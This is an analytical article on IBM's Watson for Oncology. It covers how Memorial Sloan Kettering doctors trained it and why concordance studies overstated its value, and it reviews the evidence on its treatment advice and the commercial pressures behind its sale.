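A couple of dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering physicians did this work, one type of cancer at a time. STAT's reporters watched a session on bladder cancer in which five IBM engineers sat across a table from a surgeon, a radiation specialist and a specialist in drug treatment. The group went through imaginary patients and decided what the system should recommend for each.

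The doctors had to sort the possible treatments into three groups, which the system displayed in different colours. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* defines the groups.

| Colour | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Recommended | Strong evidence supports the treatment |
| Orange | For consideration | A potentially suitable alternative |
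| Red | Not recommended | The patient has a condition that rules it out, or strong evidence is against it |

Many of the decisions were harder than these definitions suggest. The doctors had to decide, for example, how to treat patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and in his experience did not help them live longer. The alternative was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, pointed out that not every decision had a randomised trial behind it, and that it was unclear whether an option without evidence should be green. The doctors had to choose anyway, so a green label could mean that a large trial supported the treatment, or only that specialists at one hospital preferred it.

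In later sessions the team gave the system real cases from Memorial Sloan Kettering to reinforce, through repetition, what the doctors had taught it. The right answer for each case was the treatment the hospital's doctors favoured, regardless of what happened to the patient, so the system did not learn from these cases which patients had lived longest.

Learning from outcomes would have been much harder. IBM would have needed to know how thousands of patients fared over several years, and hospitals often do not record this consistently. It would also have had to separate the effects of a treatment from the reasons for choosing it. Doctors tend to give gentler drugs to frail patients, for example, so comparing survival alone could make those drugs look harmful. IBM executives acknowledged that they needed more data on real patients. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, expected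 outcomes to become more influential as hospitals got better at measuring them.

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the reliance on his colleagues' judgement an "unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. He wanted doctors who rarely see a particular cancer to benefit from the experience of those who have treated thousands of patients. This is a good argument for sharing expert opinion where nothing better exists. The Leeds program gives some reason for caution, though, since it did worse with clinicians' estimates than with real patient data. Excellent clinicians can still be wrong about some of the patterns they believe they have seen.

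### From the nurse's keyboard to the doctor's screen

Jupiter Medical Center in Florida was one of two US hospitals that had adopted Watson for Oncology by the time of the investigation. A nurse there, Jean Thompson, spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* lists information the system used, such as blood tests, genetic mutations, and the type, size and location of the tumour. IBM said the software could also extract and summarise much of this from patient records, but a clinician had to verify the result.

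One of Jupiter's patients was a 73-year-old with lung cancer. Thompson entered the patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson", and the system displayed a recommended chemotherapy regimen based on its training from Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors. The system did not cover every case. For example, it gave no advice on lung cancer patients with isolated metastatic tumours, or on some whose cancer had a driver mutation (one that makes the tumour grow) and had worsened during treatment.

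Watson for Oncology also searched the medical literature, some of which Memorial Sloan Kettering had selected, and displayed articles about the treatment. Its recommendation came from how doctors had trained it, not from these articles, whereas the passages Watson found in *Jeopardy!* had helped determine its answer.

Jupiter's oncologists had already identified the same regimen. One of them, Sujal Shah, said that the articles were helpful and made him more confident in the choice, but that the system had not directly helped him make it or told him anything new. The advice arrived in time and was apparently sound, but it did not change the decision. Checking decisions against the system could still be valuable if it sometimes exposed a mistake, but one case is not enough to determine how often that happened.

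Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, described what could go wrong when the advice and the articles came from different sources. For some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, the system recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that he normally used only when the cancer had spread there. The study it displayed in support was about patients with that spread. The doctors who trained the system may have had good reasons for the recommendation, but Kang could not learn them because the software could not explain how it reached its advice for that patient.

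Some users misunderstood where the advice came from. A senior doctor at Jupiter said the hospital told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed the database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. IBM's own statements did not clear this up. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran its health division, denied that relying on one hospital created any bias, saying the amount of data removed it. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

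Published descriptions differ on how much of the system's knowledge came from written guidelines. Scientific American attributes the recommendations entirely to the hospital's doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, describes a knowledge base that experts curated, mostly from US national guidelines and Memorial Sloan Kettering's expertise, with only limited machine learning. In both accounts, people selected the knowledge in advance, so having the computer read more would not by itself have improved its advice.

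### Why updates were slow

This way of working made the system difficult to keep current. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said that one conference presentation had recently changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. A literature search could find such a study almost immediately, but the system's recommendation would not change until the team had added new literature and cases. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," Kris said. By then the team had spent nearly six years on the system, and it covered seven types of cancer.

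IBM replied that the system was improving rapidly and would cover 12 cancers by the end of 2017. John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, told The ASCO Post that Watson now needed about 30 days to learn a new cancer, down from six to nine months. According to the study of Chinese lung cancer patients, the system received updates every one to two months.

Even that pace was barely fast enough for lung cancer. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* reports that the US guidelines for the most common form had been revised five times in 2019 by September, or about once every eight weeks. If Watson's updates came a month or two after each revision, its advice could be out of date for much of the year. A doctor who knew the latest guidelines would notice, but Watson's most obvious customers were doctors who did not have time to follow them.

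### American advice abroad

Most of Watson for Oncology's business was outside the United States, especially in India and Southeast Asia. Doctors abroad often found its advice assumed they worked in an American hospital. At Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, where doctors agreed with the system in only about a third of cases, Leif Jensen complained that it put too much weight on American studies and too little on international ones. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not pay for the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

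Memorial Sloan Kettering responded that it supplied Watson with international journals, including *The Lancet* and the *European Journal of Cancer*. This only partly answers the objection, because the journals mainly provided supporting articles, while the hospital's doctors chose the recommendations. Those doctors had also formed their preferences by treating fairly affluent patients in New York.

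This is distribution shift, as in the Leeds program, but here the advice can be unsuitable even when the facts about the patient and the disease are accurate, because the best treatment also depends on what is affordable and what side effects people will accept. Taiwan's doctors follow the same guidelines as American ones, and Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center expected the advice to be useful there. He would still have to adjust it, because his patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects.

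IBM said that hospitals could customise the system for local practice, drug supplies and costs, and that it had introduced tools to make this cheaper. Doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, so the hospital customised the system to match. Nan Chen, who managed the program there, found that the doctors saw little point in it because they already knew their own treatments and did not need a computer to repeat them.

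UB Songdo Hospital, in Mongolia's capital, had no cancer specialists, and Chen thought the customised version was extremely useful there. General doctors followed its advice in nearly 100% of cases. This is the strongest case for Watson for Oncology, because the realistic alternative was treatment by someone with little or no cancer training. Chen's account calls for some caution, because his company was the hospital's majority owner and he gave no figures on how patients fared. Doctors who follow nearly every recommendation are also unlikely to catch a bad one, and the hospitals that most needed the system's advice were the least able to check it.

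### Watson for Genomics

IBM also sold a separate product for interpreting a tumor's genetic mutations. The company approached about 20 cancer centers that had such data, according to UNC Alumni, which described Watson at the time as a solution searching for a problem. One of the centers was at the University of North Carolina, where a board of doctors and scientists examined each patient's mutations and looked for matching drugs or clinical trials.

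In *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*, Patel, Michelini and colleagues reran 1,018 of the board's past cases through Watson for Genomics. The software received the type of cancer and a list of genetic changes. It discarded harmless mutations, then looked for approved or experimental drugs that targeted the rest and for trials still recruiting. Each case took about three minutes.

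Watson found every mutation that the board had considered actionable, meaning that a drug might target it. It also found others in 323 patients (32%), and most of these mutations could qualify a patient for a clinical trial. In nearly a quarter of the 323, the mutation counted as actionable because of a trial that had opened within the previous month.

This task suited Watson's strengths better than choosing a treatment did, because the useful fact, such as a new trial for people with a particular mutation, was already written down somewhere, like the answer to a quiz clue. But the figure of 323 patients overstates the advantage, since all the additional findings came from just seven genes that were missing from the board's list. Once the university's experts had approved those seven, people working from the updated list could have found the same mutations without Watson, at least until the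 next relevant trial opened. Many of the paper's authors worked for IBM.

Few of the patients could still benefit. Of the 323, 98 had died, 145 had no sign of remaining disease, and 33 had left the study or lost contact. The board thought the findings could matter for the other 47, confirmed them with a second test, and reported them to the patients' doctors. As far as Patel and colleagues knew, none of the patients entered a clinical trial as a result.

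## How good was Watson for Oncology's advice?

Most of the published evidence on Watson for Oncology's advice comes from concordance studies, which measure how often the system and a hospital's doctors choose the same treatment. Researchers usually start with patients whose treatment has already been chosen by the doctors or by a tumour board (a group of specialists who decide together). After each patient's details are entered into Watson, the researchers check whether the system lists the doctors' choice as green ("recommended"), orange ("for consideration") or red ("not recommended"), or doesn't list it at all.

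### What counts as a match

The measured rate of agreement depends heavily on whether orange options count. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. It reported agreement in 81.5% of 1,807 cases when green and orange options both counted, and in 52.7% of 2,463 cases when only green options did.

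The higher figure appears to contain a mistake. The paper's tables list 1,026 matches among patients with stage I to III cancer and 496 among those with stage IV, a total of 1,522, or 84.2%. The two headline figures also cover different patients, because one large Korean study reported only the green matches. For the 1,738 cases with complete data, the doctors' choice was green in 55.2%, orange in 28.9%, red in 9.6% and missing from Watson's list in 6.3%. Counting orange as agreement therefore raises the rate from 55% to 84% without changing the advice.

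The effect is just as large within single studies. The table uses figures collected in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023), a review of 31 studies, 23 of them on Watson. The stomach cancer figures come from *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019).

| Cancer and country | Cases | Green only | Green or orange |
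|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, India | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Breast, China | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| Cervical, China | 246 | 42% | 73% |
| Colorectal, South Korea | 69 | 46% | 87% |
| Stomach, South Korea | 65 | 42% | 88% |

Orange marks a suitable alternative, so counting it as agreement is reasonable when checking whether Watson rates specialists' existing choices as acceptable. But a doctor with no cancer training would presumably follow the green option, so the stricter figure, which counts only green, is a better guide to what would happen in that doctor's hospital.

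Mixing the two definitions can make similar results look different. Oehring and colleagues warn about this, but they still contrast 48.9% agreement in a Korean colon cancer study with 87% in a Korean colorectal study. According to Zhou and colleagues, the 48.9% counts only green options. Counted the same way, the other study's figure is 46.4%, so the two hospitals agreed with Watson about equally often.

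The best-known result, 93% agreement on breast cancer, came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru. Researchers there compared Watson with a board of 12 to 15 oncologists that met weekly, The ASCO Post reported. When the team first presented its findings, overall agreement was 90%, but Fierce Biotech reported 80% for cancer that had not spread to distant organs and 45% for cancer that had. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates in both groups, so the two lower figures probably used a stricter definition of agreement.

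Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, criticised the published version of this study for leaving out many patients and for calculating agreement twice, which gave the oncologists a chance to change their preferred treatment in between (summarised in Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020, *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*). Agreement is also easier to reach if doctors have seen Watson's answer. Choi and colleagues write that their tumour board had already decided on all the cases, but also that it referred to Watson's choice when making its final decision, so it's unclear how independent the board's decisions were from Watson's.

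Excluding cases that Watson could not handle also raises the agreement rate. The study of Chinese lung cancer patients started with 182 cases, dropped 33 that Watson did not support, and found agreement in 65.8% of the remaining 149. If the 33 counted as disagreements, the rate would be about 54%.

### Why doctors disagreed with Watson

Agreement also varied between cancers and countries. With orange options counted, Zhou and colleagues found the highest agreement for breast cancer (89.0%) and the lowest for stomach cancer (57.9%). Single hospitals differed much more. For stomach cancer, one Chinese center agreed with Watson in 12% of about 40 cases, while a Thai hospital reported 78%. For lung cancer, agreement was 65.8% in China, while Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* reported 96.4% for 112 cases in India.

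The stage of the disease made a less consistent difference. Zhou and colleagues found more agreement at stages I to III than at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. For colorectal cancer the rates were 91.2% and 74.8%. We might expect this, because doctors have less evidence to guide them in advanced disease. But the pattern was reversed in lung cancer. Oehring and colleagues, who grouped stage III with stage IV, also found that breast cancer doctors agreed with Watson more often in the later stages (84.1%) than in the earlier ones (72.8%).

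Choi and colleagues recorded a reason for each of the 38 stomach cancer cases in which their board did not choose a green option. In 30 of them, the Korean doctors preferred different drugs or did not add radiation. The board gave 19 of these patients S-1, a drug combination routine in Korea but not in the United States, after their tumours had been removed. Three other patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused a drug that their insurance did not cover. Only two disagreements arose because Watson failed to account for something in a complicated medical history. One of these patients had responded well to a drug combination that the doctors wanted to use again, but Watson recommended something else.

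The Chinese lung cancer researchers reached a similar conclusion. They estimated that adding two drugs widely used in China would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

Most of these disagreements are therefore a form of distribution shift, and they do not show that Watson's advice was medically unsound in New York. A hospital could also fix many of them by customising the system, as IBM proposed.

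A few disagreements were more worrying. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient with lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard treatment, which could have spread the infection and quickly killed the patient. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first. In another case, Watson ruled out a drug combination for a colon cancer patient because of one poor kidney test. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the drugs. Such cases seem to have been rare, but they matter because a less experienced doctor might not have noticed the problem.

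One of the lowest overall agreement rates came from Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, which never published its results, so Tupasela and Di Nucci learned the details from interviews. The hospital tested Watson on 31 virtual patients in 2017. One doctor said the advice completely matched the doctors' choice in a third of the cases, was acceptable but not fully what they would choose in another third, and was "seriously flawed" in the rest. If the middle group counted as agreement, the rate would be about two thirds, closer to the results from other countries. With only 31 cases, an observed rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 50%.

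The Danish doctors blamed local differences for much of the gap. They objected to Watson's reliance on American studies and trusted Nordic research more because Nordic countries keep cancer registries covering the whole population. But specialists at a leading hospital considered a third of the advice seriously flawed, which is hard to dismiss as a difference in preference. Rigshospitalet decided not to buy the system.

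### Why agreement cannot show benefit

Even a perfect concordance rate would not show that Watson helped anyone. Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and a hospital's doctors choose it for 80 of them. The table compares three imaginary systems.

| System | Agreement with the doctors | Patients for whom the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctors exactly | 100% | 80 |
| Always right | 80% | 100 |
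| Repeats all 20 of the doctors' mistakes and adds 20 of its own | 80% | 60 |

The system that copies the doctors gets the highest score, but they learn nothing from it. The other two get the same score, although following one would help 20 patients and following the other would harm 20.

Tupasela and Di Nucci make this argument with four scenarios. When Watson and the doctors agree, they may both be right, and Watson only confirms what the doctors knew. They may also both be wrong, and the agreement gives the doctors false confidence. When they disagree, either side may be right. The concordance rate does not distinguish between these scenarios because it does not measure how patients fared.

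IBM partly accepted this point. Business Insider reported that the company did not expect Watson to agree with doctors every time, because it would then add little value. Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, told Fierce Biotech that the Indian study was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right. But he also said that 90% agreement showed the system was useful.

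Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, distinguish between handing a task to a machine because it does the task better and doing so because it saves resources. If a hospital wants to save its specialists' time, high agreement with them can be good evidence for the more modest claim that the system is good enough. But agreement justifies the purchase only if the system saves time and the remaining disagreements are mostly harmless.

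Comparing Watson and the experts with the correct answer is feasible for many diagnoses, because surgery or a later test can settle them. It's much harder for treatment, since nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on the other drug. Di Nucci and colleagues conclude that no gold standard existed that was independent of both Watson and the experts. A panel of doctors who don't know which treatment came from the computer is an imperfect substitute, but it can at least conclude that the experts were wrong.

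### The masked comparison in Bangkok

In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) compared Watson's advice with doctors' decisions at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand. They used the records of patients treated there for breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018. The doctors had chosen the treatments without seeing Watson's advice. Nurses later entered the cases into Watson, and an oncologist checked the data.

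The researchers paired each treatment the doctors had given with a green option from Watson. In 166 of the 313 pairs, the two treatments were identical. For the other 147, the researchers hid the source of each treatment, put the pairs in random order and showed them to a panel of experienced oncologists from the same hospital. The panel decided by consensus whether each treatment was acceptable and, if both were, whether it preferred one.

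| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 |
| Both acceptable, no preference | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, doctors' preferred | 14 |
| Only the doctors' choice acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's option acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson's option was unacceptable in 47 + 28 = 75 pairs, or 24% of the total, and the doctors' choice was unacceptable in 19 + 28 = 47 pairs, or 15%. Both figures may be too low, because nobody reviewed the identical pairs and some of those treatments could also have been unacceptable. Any such cases would raise both counts equally, so the gap would still be 28 pairs.

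The paper's abstract instead emphasises that 70% of Watson's options were identical to the doctors' treatment or acceptable alternatives to it. This counts the 219 pairs in which neither option was unacceptable, but leaves out the 19 in which only Watson's was acceptable. If the identical treatments were all acceptable, Watson's options were acceptable in 238 pairs (76%) and the doctors' in 266 (85%). The conclusion also states that the panel favoured each side in a roughly equal number of cases. That is true of the 32 pairs in which the panel accepted both options but preferred one. Including the pairs in which it accepted only one option, the panel favoured the doctors 61 times and Watson 37 times.

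The gap was much wider for some cancers than for others.

| Cancer | Pairs | Watson's option unacceptable | Doctors' choice unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 36 (29%) | 33 (26%) |
| Lung | 88 | 24 (27%) | 9 (10%) |
| Colon | 70 | 11 (16%) | 3 (4%) |
| Rectal | 29 | 4 (14%) | 2 (7%) |

An earlier concordance study at Bumrungrad, quoted by Di Nucci and colleagues, found 91% agreement for lung cancer. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they covered different patients and the earlier one counted orange options. A hospital that saw only the 91% figure would have had little reason to expect its own specialists to reject more than a quarter of Watson's green options for lung cancer.

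Some examples show what the panel objected to. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, it considered Watson's chemotherapy too toxic at that age. For a 70-year-old whose lung cancer had spread, it rejected the doctors' decision to give only radiation to ease symptoms and accepted Watson's drug treatment. In a case of rectal cancer, it found both options out of date. The panel met in 2019, after standards had changed, which probably explains some of the pairs in which it accepted neither option.

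The study's design favoured Watson in some ways and the doctors in others. It included only cases for which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed one of the most common complaints about the system. It also counted a pair as identical if the doctors' choice matched any of Watson's green options. IBM paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. But the panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that followed the hospital's own practice, which favoured the hospital's doctors. The panel might also have recognised a colleague's habits even with the source hidden.

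We therefore cannot infer from the results how often Watson's advice would have harmed a patient. They do show that, by this hospital's standards, its specialists made better choices without Watson than Watson made alone. But the specialists were far from perfect. In 19 pairs Watson had an acceptable option where they did not, so a doctor who could reliably tell good advice from bad would have got some benefit from consulting it.

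### The internal documents

IBM had heard similar complaints from its customers. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes parts of two slide presentations that Norden gave to colleagues in June and July 2017. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

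In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carries a prominent warning against giving it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from a test and did not concern a real patient.

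The presentations blamed Watson's training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer, using hypothetical patients. The team had chosen the number of cases without advice from statisticians, and it ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the method, saying that the team had begun with historical cases but that these did not always reflect the newest treatments, and that invented cases could cover more options. This is a fair reason to use some invented cases, especially for lung cancer, where treatment changes quickly. But someone still has to check that such cases resemble the patients doctors see, and a few hundred cases can easily miss a dangerous combination such as lung cancer with severe bleeding.

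One slide presentation also stated that IBM's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden warned that a rigorous study would now be very risky because it could embarrass IBM or seriously damage the business. He also thought the system as designed was unlikely to improve guideline adherence, costs or quality measures, the results sophisticated customers would want to see.

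IBM answered that it had continuously improved the product using feedback and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the previous year. Healthcare Dive adds that, by the company's count, the system had supported the care of 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. These figures show how widely hospitals used Watson but don't measure whether its advice was right.

The documents are credible because they came from a senior IBM doctor with no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults. But STAT saw only parts of the slides, and a few examples cannot show how often Watson made dangerous recommendations. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in those parts. Healthcare Dive overstated this by reporting that no patients had died because of the advice. The Bangkok study suggests that the problem with bevacizumab was not unique to one test case. Its panel rejected a combination containing the drug for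 one lung cancer patient, partly because of the risk of bleeding, though it accepted the same combination for another.

### Saving time and helping non-specialists

Watson's defenders could reply that it was meant to support doctors by saving time and helping those with less expertise. A small Chinese study cited by Zhou and colleagues supports the claim about time. Watson took 7.3 minutes on average to produce a report on a colon cancer patient, compared with 15.5 minutes for a tumour board's discussion.

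*Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani, 2022), an overview funded by IBM, reports that Watson needed about 40 seconds per case at one Indian hospital. But collecting and entering the data took 20 minutes, falling to 12 with practice, and patients whose cancer had spread took 5 to 7 minutes longer. Watson therefore adds work if the board of specialists still discusses every patient. Replacing the discussion could save a lot of time, since a 15-minute meeting of ten specialists uses two and a half hours of their combined time, but IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering told hospitals to use the system alongside doctors' judgement.

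Some evidence suggests that Watson changed specialists' minds. Emani reports that an Indian tumour board revised its decision in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing what Watson provided. In 55% of these cases, the reason was evidence about newer treatments. A study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer cases found that decisions changed in only 5%. According to Suwanvecho and colleagues, the same Chinese research showed that adherence to guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. Changing 5% of decisions cannot raise adherence by 8 percentage points across the same cases, so the adherence figures probably cover only some of them. Neither the Indian nor the Chinese researchers reported whether patients did better after the changes.

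Watson should help doctors more when they know less about a cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 88 breast cancer cases at a center in New Jersey. Without help, three breast cancer specialists chose green or orange options in 87.9% of their reviews, and ten oncologists who normally treated other cancers did so in 75.5%. The ten oncologists' rate rose to 95.3% after they saw Watson's options and data on how similar patients had been treated.

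McNamara and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM, describe this as an improvement in treatment decisions. But doctors were scored against Watson's own categories, so one who always followed its advice would score 100%, even where Watson was wrong. Because the specialists usually agreed with Watson, moving towards its advice probably brought the other doctors closer to expert practice in most cases. But they ended up agreeing with it more often than the specialists did, which suggests that they followed it in some cases where a specialist would have objected. In one of these disputed cases, Watson recommended chemotherapy for a 77-year-old with a small, early tumour, while two of the three specialists chose hormone treatment.

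The same uncertainty applies to UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, where general doctors without cancer training followed Watson's advice almost every time. A concordance study there would find nearly perfect agreement, but it would measure only how closely the doctors followed the system. Judging whether Watson helped requires comparing its advice with what the doctors would have done without it. If specialists would reject a quarter of Watson's recommendations, as in Bangkok, but half of the general doctors' own choices, patients could still benefit. This is plausible, but nobody published the comparison, which would require outside experts to judge the decisions or data on how the patients fared.

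### Did patients live longer?

A few researchers did look at survival. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) covers 175 patients whom a Chinese hospital had already treated. In 117 cases, the treatment matched one of Watson's green or orange options. Patients whose treatment did not match had 2.8 times the risk of dying at any given time, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to just over 6. A Chinese study of stomach cancer also found better survival among patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice.

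The study by Mao and colleagues does not show that following Watson's advice would have saved the patients who were treated differently. Doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is frail, has other illnesses or cannot afford the usual drugs, and all of these can shorten life. Treatment matched Watson's advice in 87.5% of stage I cases but only 47.1% of stage IV cases, so the patients whose treatment did not match were sicker on average. The researchers adjusted statistically for other risk factors, but could only account for those the hospital recorded. They followed patients for at most three years, saw few deaths, and called for a large randomised trial.

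These studies also did not test the use of Watson. The doctors had chosen the treatments without it, so both groups of patients being compared received ordinary care. Measuring Watson's effect would require a randomised trial of doctors with and without it. None of the nine studies in Zhou and colleagues' analysis used random assignment. Oehring and colleagues found that only three of their 31 studies followed cases forward in time, and all three tested other systems.

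## Why did IBM sell ahead of the evidence, and why did hospitals buy?

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology around 2014. Scientific American reported that, three years later, the only studies of it were conference abstracts, and that all but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. IBM and the hospitals each had reasons to go ahead anyway, and regulators did not stop them.

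### A company in need of a new business

In July 2017 IBM reported its 21st straight quarter of falling revenue. According to The Wall Street Journal's *IBM Sputters As Sales Fall Again* (2017), revenue fell 4.7% to $19.3 billion, and profit margins narrowed in every division, including the one responsible for Watson. That puts the start of the decline in the spring of 2012, about when MD Anderson signed its first Watson contract. Chief executive Ginni Rometty was relying on cloud computing and AI to turn the company around. IBM valued the health care market at $200 billion over the next several years, second only to financial services.

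Rometty called health care the company's "moon shot". IBM had started advertising the idea the day after the *Jeopardy!* broadcast, and its later Watson commercials featured Serena Williams, Bob Dylan and Jon Hamm. One sales representative claimed the system could find "even new approaches" to cancer care, although Watson for Oncology could only recommend what doctors had taught it.

*Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017) reports that Rometty would not publish separate results for Watson because she wanted to protect a young business. That reason is common, but without those results nobody outside IBM could compare Watson's advertising with its sales, and investors had little besides the advertising to go on.

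Watson for Oncology itself can't have earned much. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. By IBM's count, the system had supported the care of 84,000 patients by mid-2018. If hospitals paid for all of them, the total would be between $17 million and $84 million over about four years, less than half a percent of IBM's revenue in a single quarter. The system was probably worth more to IBM as publicity for its other Watson products.

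IBM spent far more on buying companies. It launched its Watson Health division in April 2015 and spent about $4 billion on acquisitions in under 12 months, according to the trade magazine MM+M. The largest was Truven Health Analytics, a health data company with more than 8,500 clients, for $2.6 billion. Fortune's *IBM Is Buying Truven to Boost Its Watson Health Unit* (2016) adds that IBM had paid $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, a maker of medical imaging software. Most of the rest presumably went on two smaller analytics companies, Phytel and Explorys. By April 2016 Watson Health had around 5,500 staff.

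IBM made these purchases partly to ease Watson's shortage of training data, and Truven alone brought access to 100 million patient records. But Truven's main database consists of insurance claims, which show what an insurer paid for and usually lack details needed to advise on cancer treatment, such as how far a tumour has spread. More than a year after the purchase, doctors were still training Watson for Oncology on invented patients.

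INSEAD's *Challenges in Commercial Deployment of AI* (2023), a business-school case study, describes how IBM increased its commitment in response to laboratory successes, while its salesforce oversold the economic benefits. Each purchase also made it harder to admit that the best-known product wasn't ready.

### Warnings from inside the company

Some IBM experts had urged caution. Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* summarises a 2021 New York Times article for which Steve Lohr interviewed several of them. David Ferrucci, who led the *Jeopardy!* project, had told colleagues that Watson was built to recognise word patterns and predict answers, and was not ready to answer every kind of commercial question. He said this "wasn't the marketing message", and left IBM the following year.

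Martin Kohn, the IBM Research physician who had listed Watson's limitations in 2012, recalled recommending small demonstrations to establish its credibility, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. A prediction about a drug reaction would have been much easier to check than a cancer treatment recommendation, because a bad reaction often appears within days or weeks and a doctor can record it.

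Both men's accounts are believable, even though people tend to remember their own doubts after a failure, because both had described the system's limits in presentations before the cancer products went on sale. It is less clear how forcefully they objected or which managers heard them. Manoj Saxena, who once ran the Watson business, told Lohr that the original goals were laudable but that the work was far harder and slower than anticipated.

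Managers apparently ignored the warnings, as the incentives explanation predicts, but somebody probably warned against most successful products too.

### What the hospitals wanted

A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson for Oncology "for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision," but could not use it for most cases. Healthcare Dive quotes the remark, which comes from the internal IBM slides of 2017. Advisory Board (2018) reports that, according to the same slides, doctors at other hospitals that helped to promote Watson had also told IBM privately that it was not useful for treating patients.

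A hospital that buys a system for its prestige can profit from it even if the advice is useless. Suppose a hospital pays $500 per patient, a fee within IBM's range, for 400 cancer patients a year, and earns $10,000 from each additional patient it attracts. If the famous name brings in 20 more patients, the hospital recovers its $200,000 even if no treatment changes. The figures other than the fee are hypothetical, and many hospitals had higher costs because they also paid for consultants and for connecting Watson to their medical records, or else had staff type in every case.

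Many buyers had better reasons than prestige. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India said that for every case his tumour board discussed, it had no time for five others. A system that usually agreed with the board could give those patients something close to the board's opinion. As in Mongolia, the benefit depends on what care those patients would otherwise have received.

At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a room with five doctors while a large television displayed Watson's options. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, valued two effects that had little to do with better recommendations. Patients received a packet with their treatment options and the relevant articles, which helped them disagree with their doctor. Junior doctors could also use the survival figures on the screen to challenge their seniors, who would find it humiliating to insist on another treatment.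 That embarrassment is useful when the senior doctor is wrong, but it could also stop an experienced doctor from objecting when Watson is wrong.

Lee saw no need to wait for more research because he thought every field of medicine would eventually adopt AI, so his hospital might as well start early. Even if he was right about AI in general, it doesn't follow that a hospital should buy this particular system, or buy it before someone had tested it.

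Hospitals could run their own tests, as Rigshospitalet in Denmark did before turning Watson down. Martijn van Oijen, an epidemiologist in Amsterdam, said the Netherlands also had reservations about a system built around the preferences of one American hospital. Both countries have plenty of cancer specialists, so they had less to gain than Mongolia did.

### Why IBM did not run a trial

IBM could sell Watson for Oncology in the United States and South Korea without first running a clinical trial, according to Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and author of a book on AI in health care. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, thought IBM should have had to prove the system safe and effective first, because it played a role in treating patients. According to MM+M, the US Food and Drug Administration was still working out in 2021 how best to regulate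 AI in clinical settings.

One defence of the lighter rules is that a doctor always made the final decision, but that is a weak safeguard at a hospital without cancer specialists.

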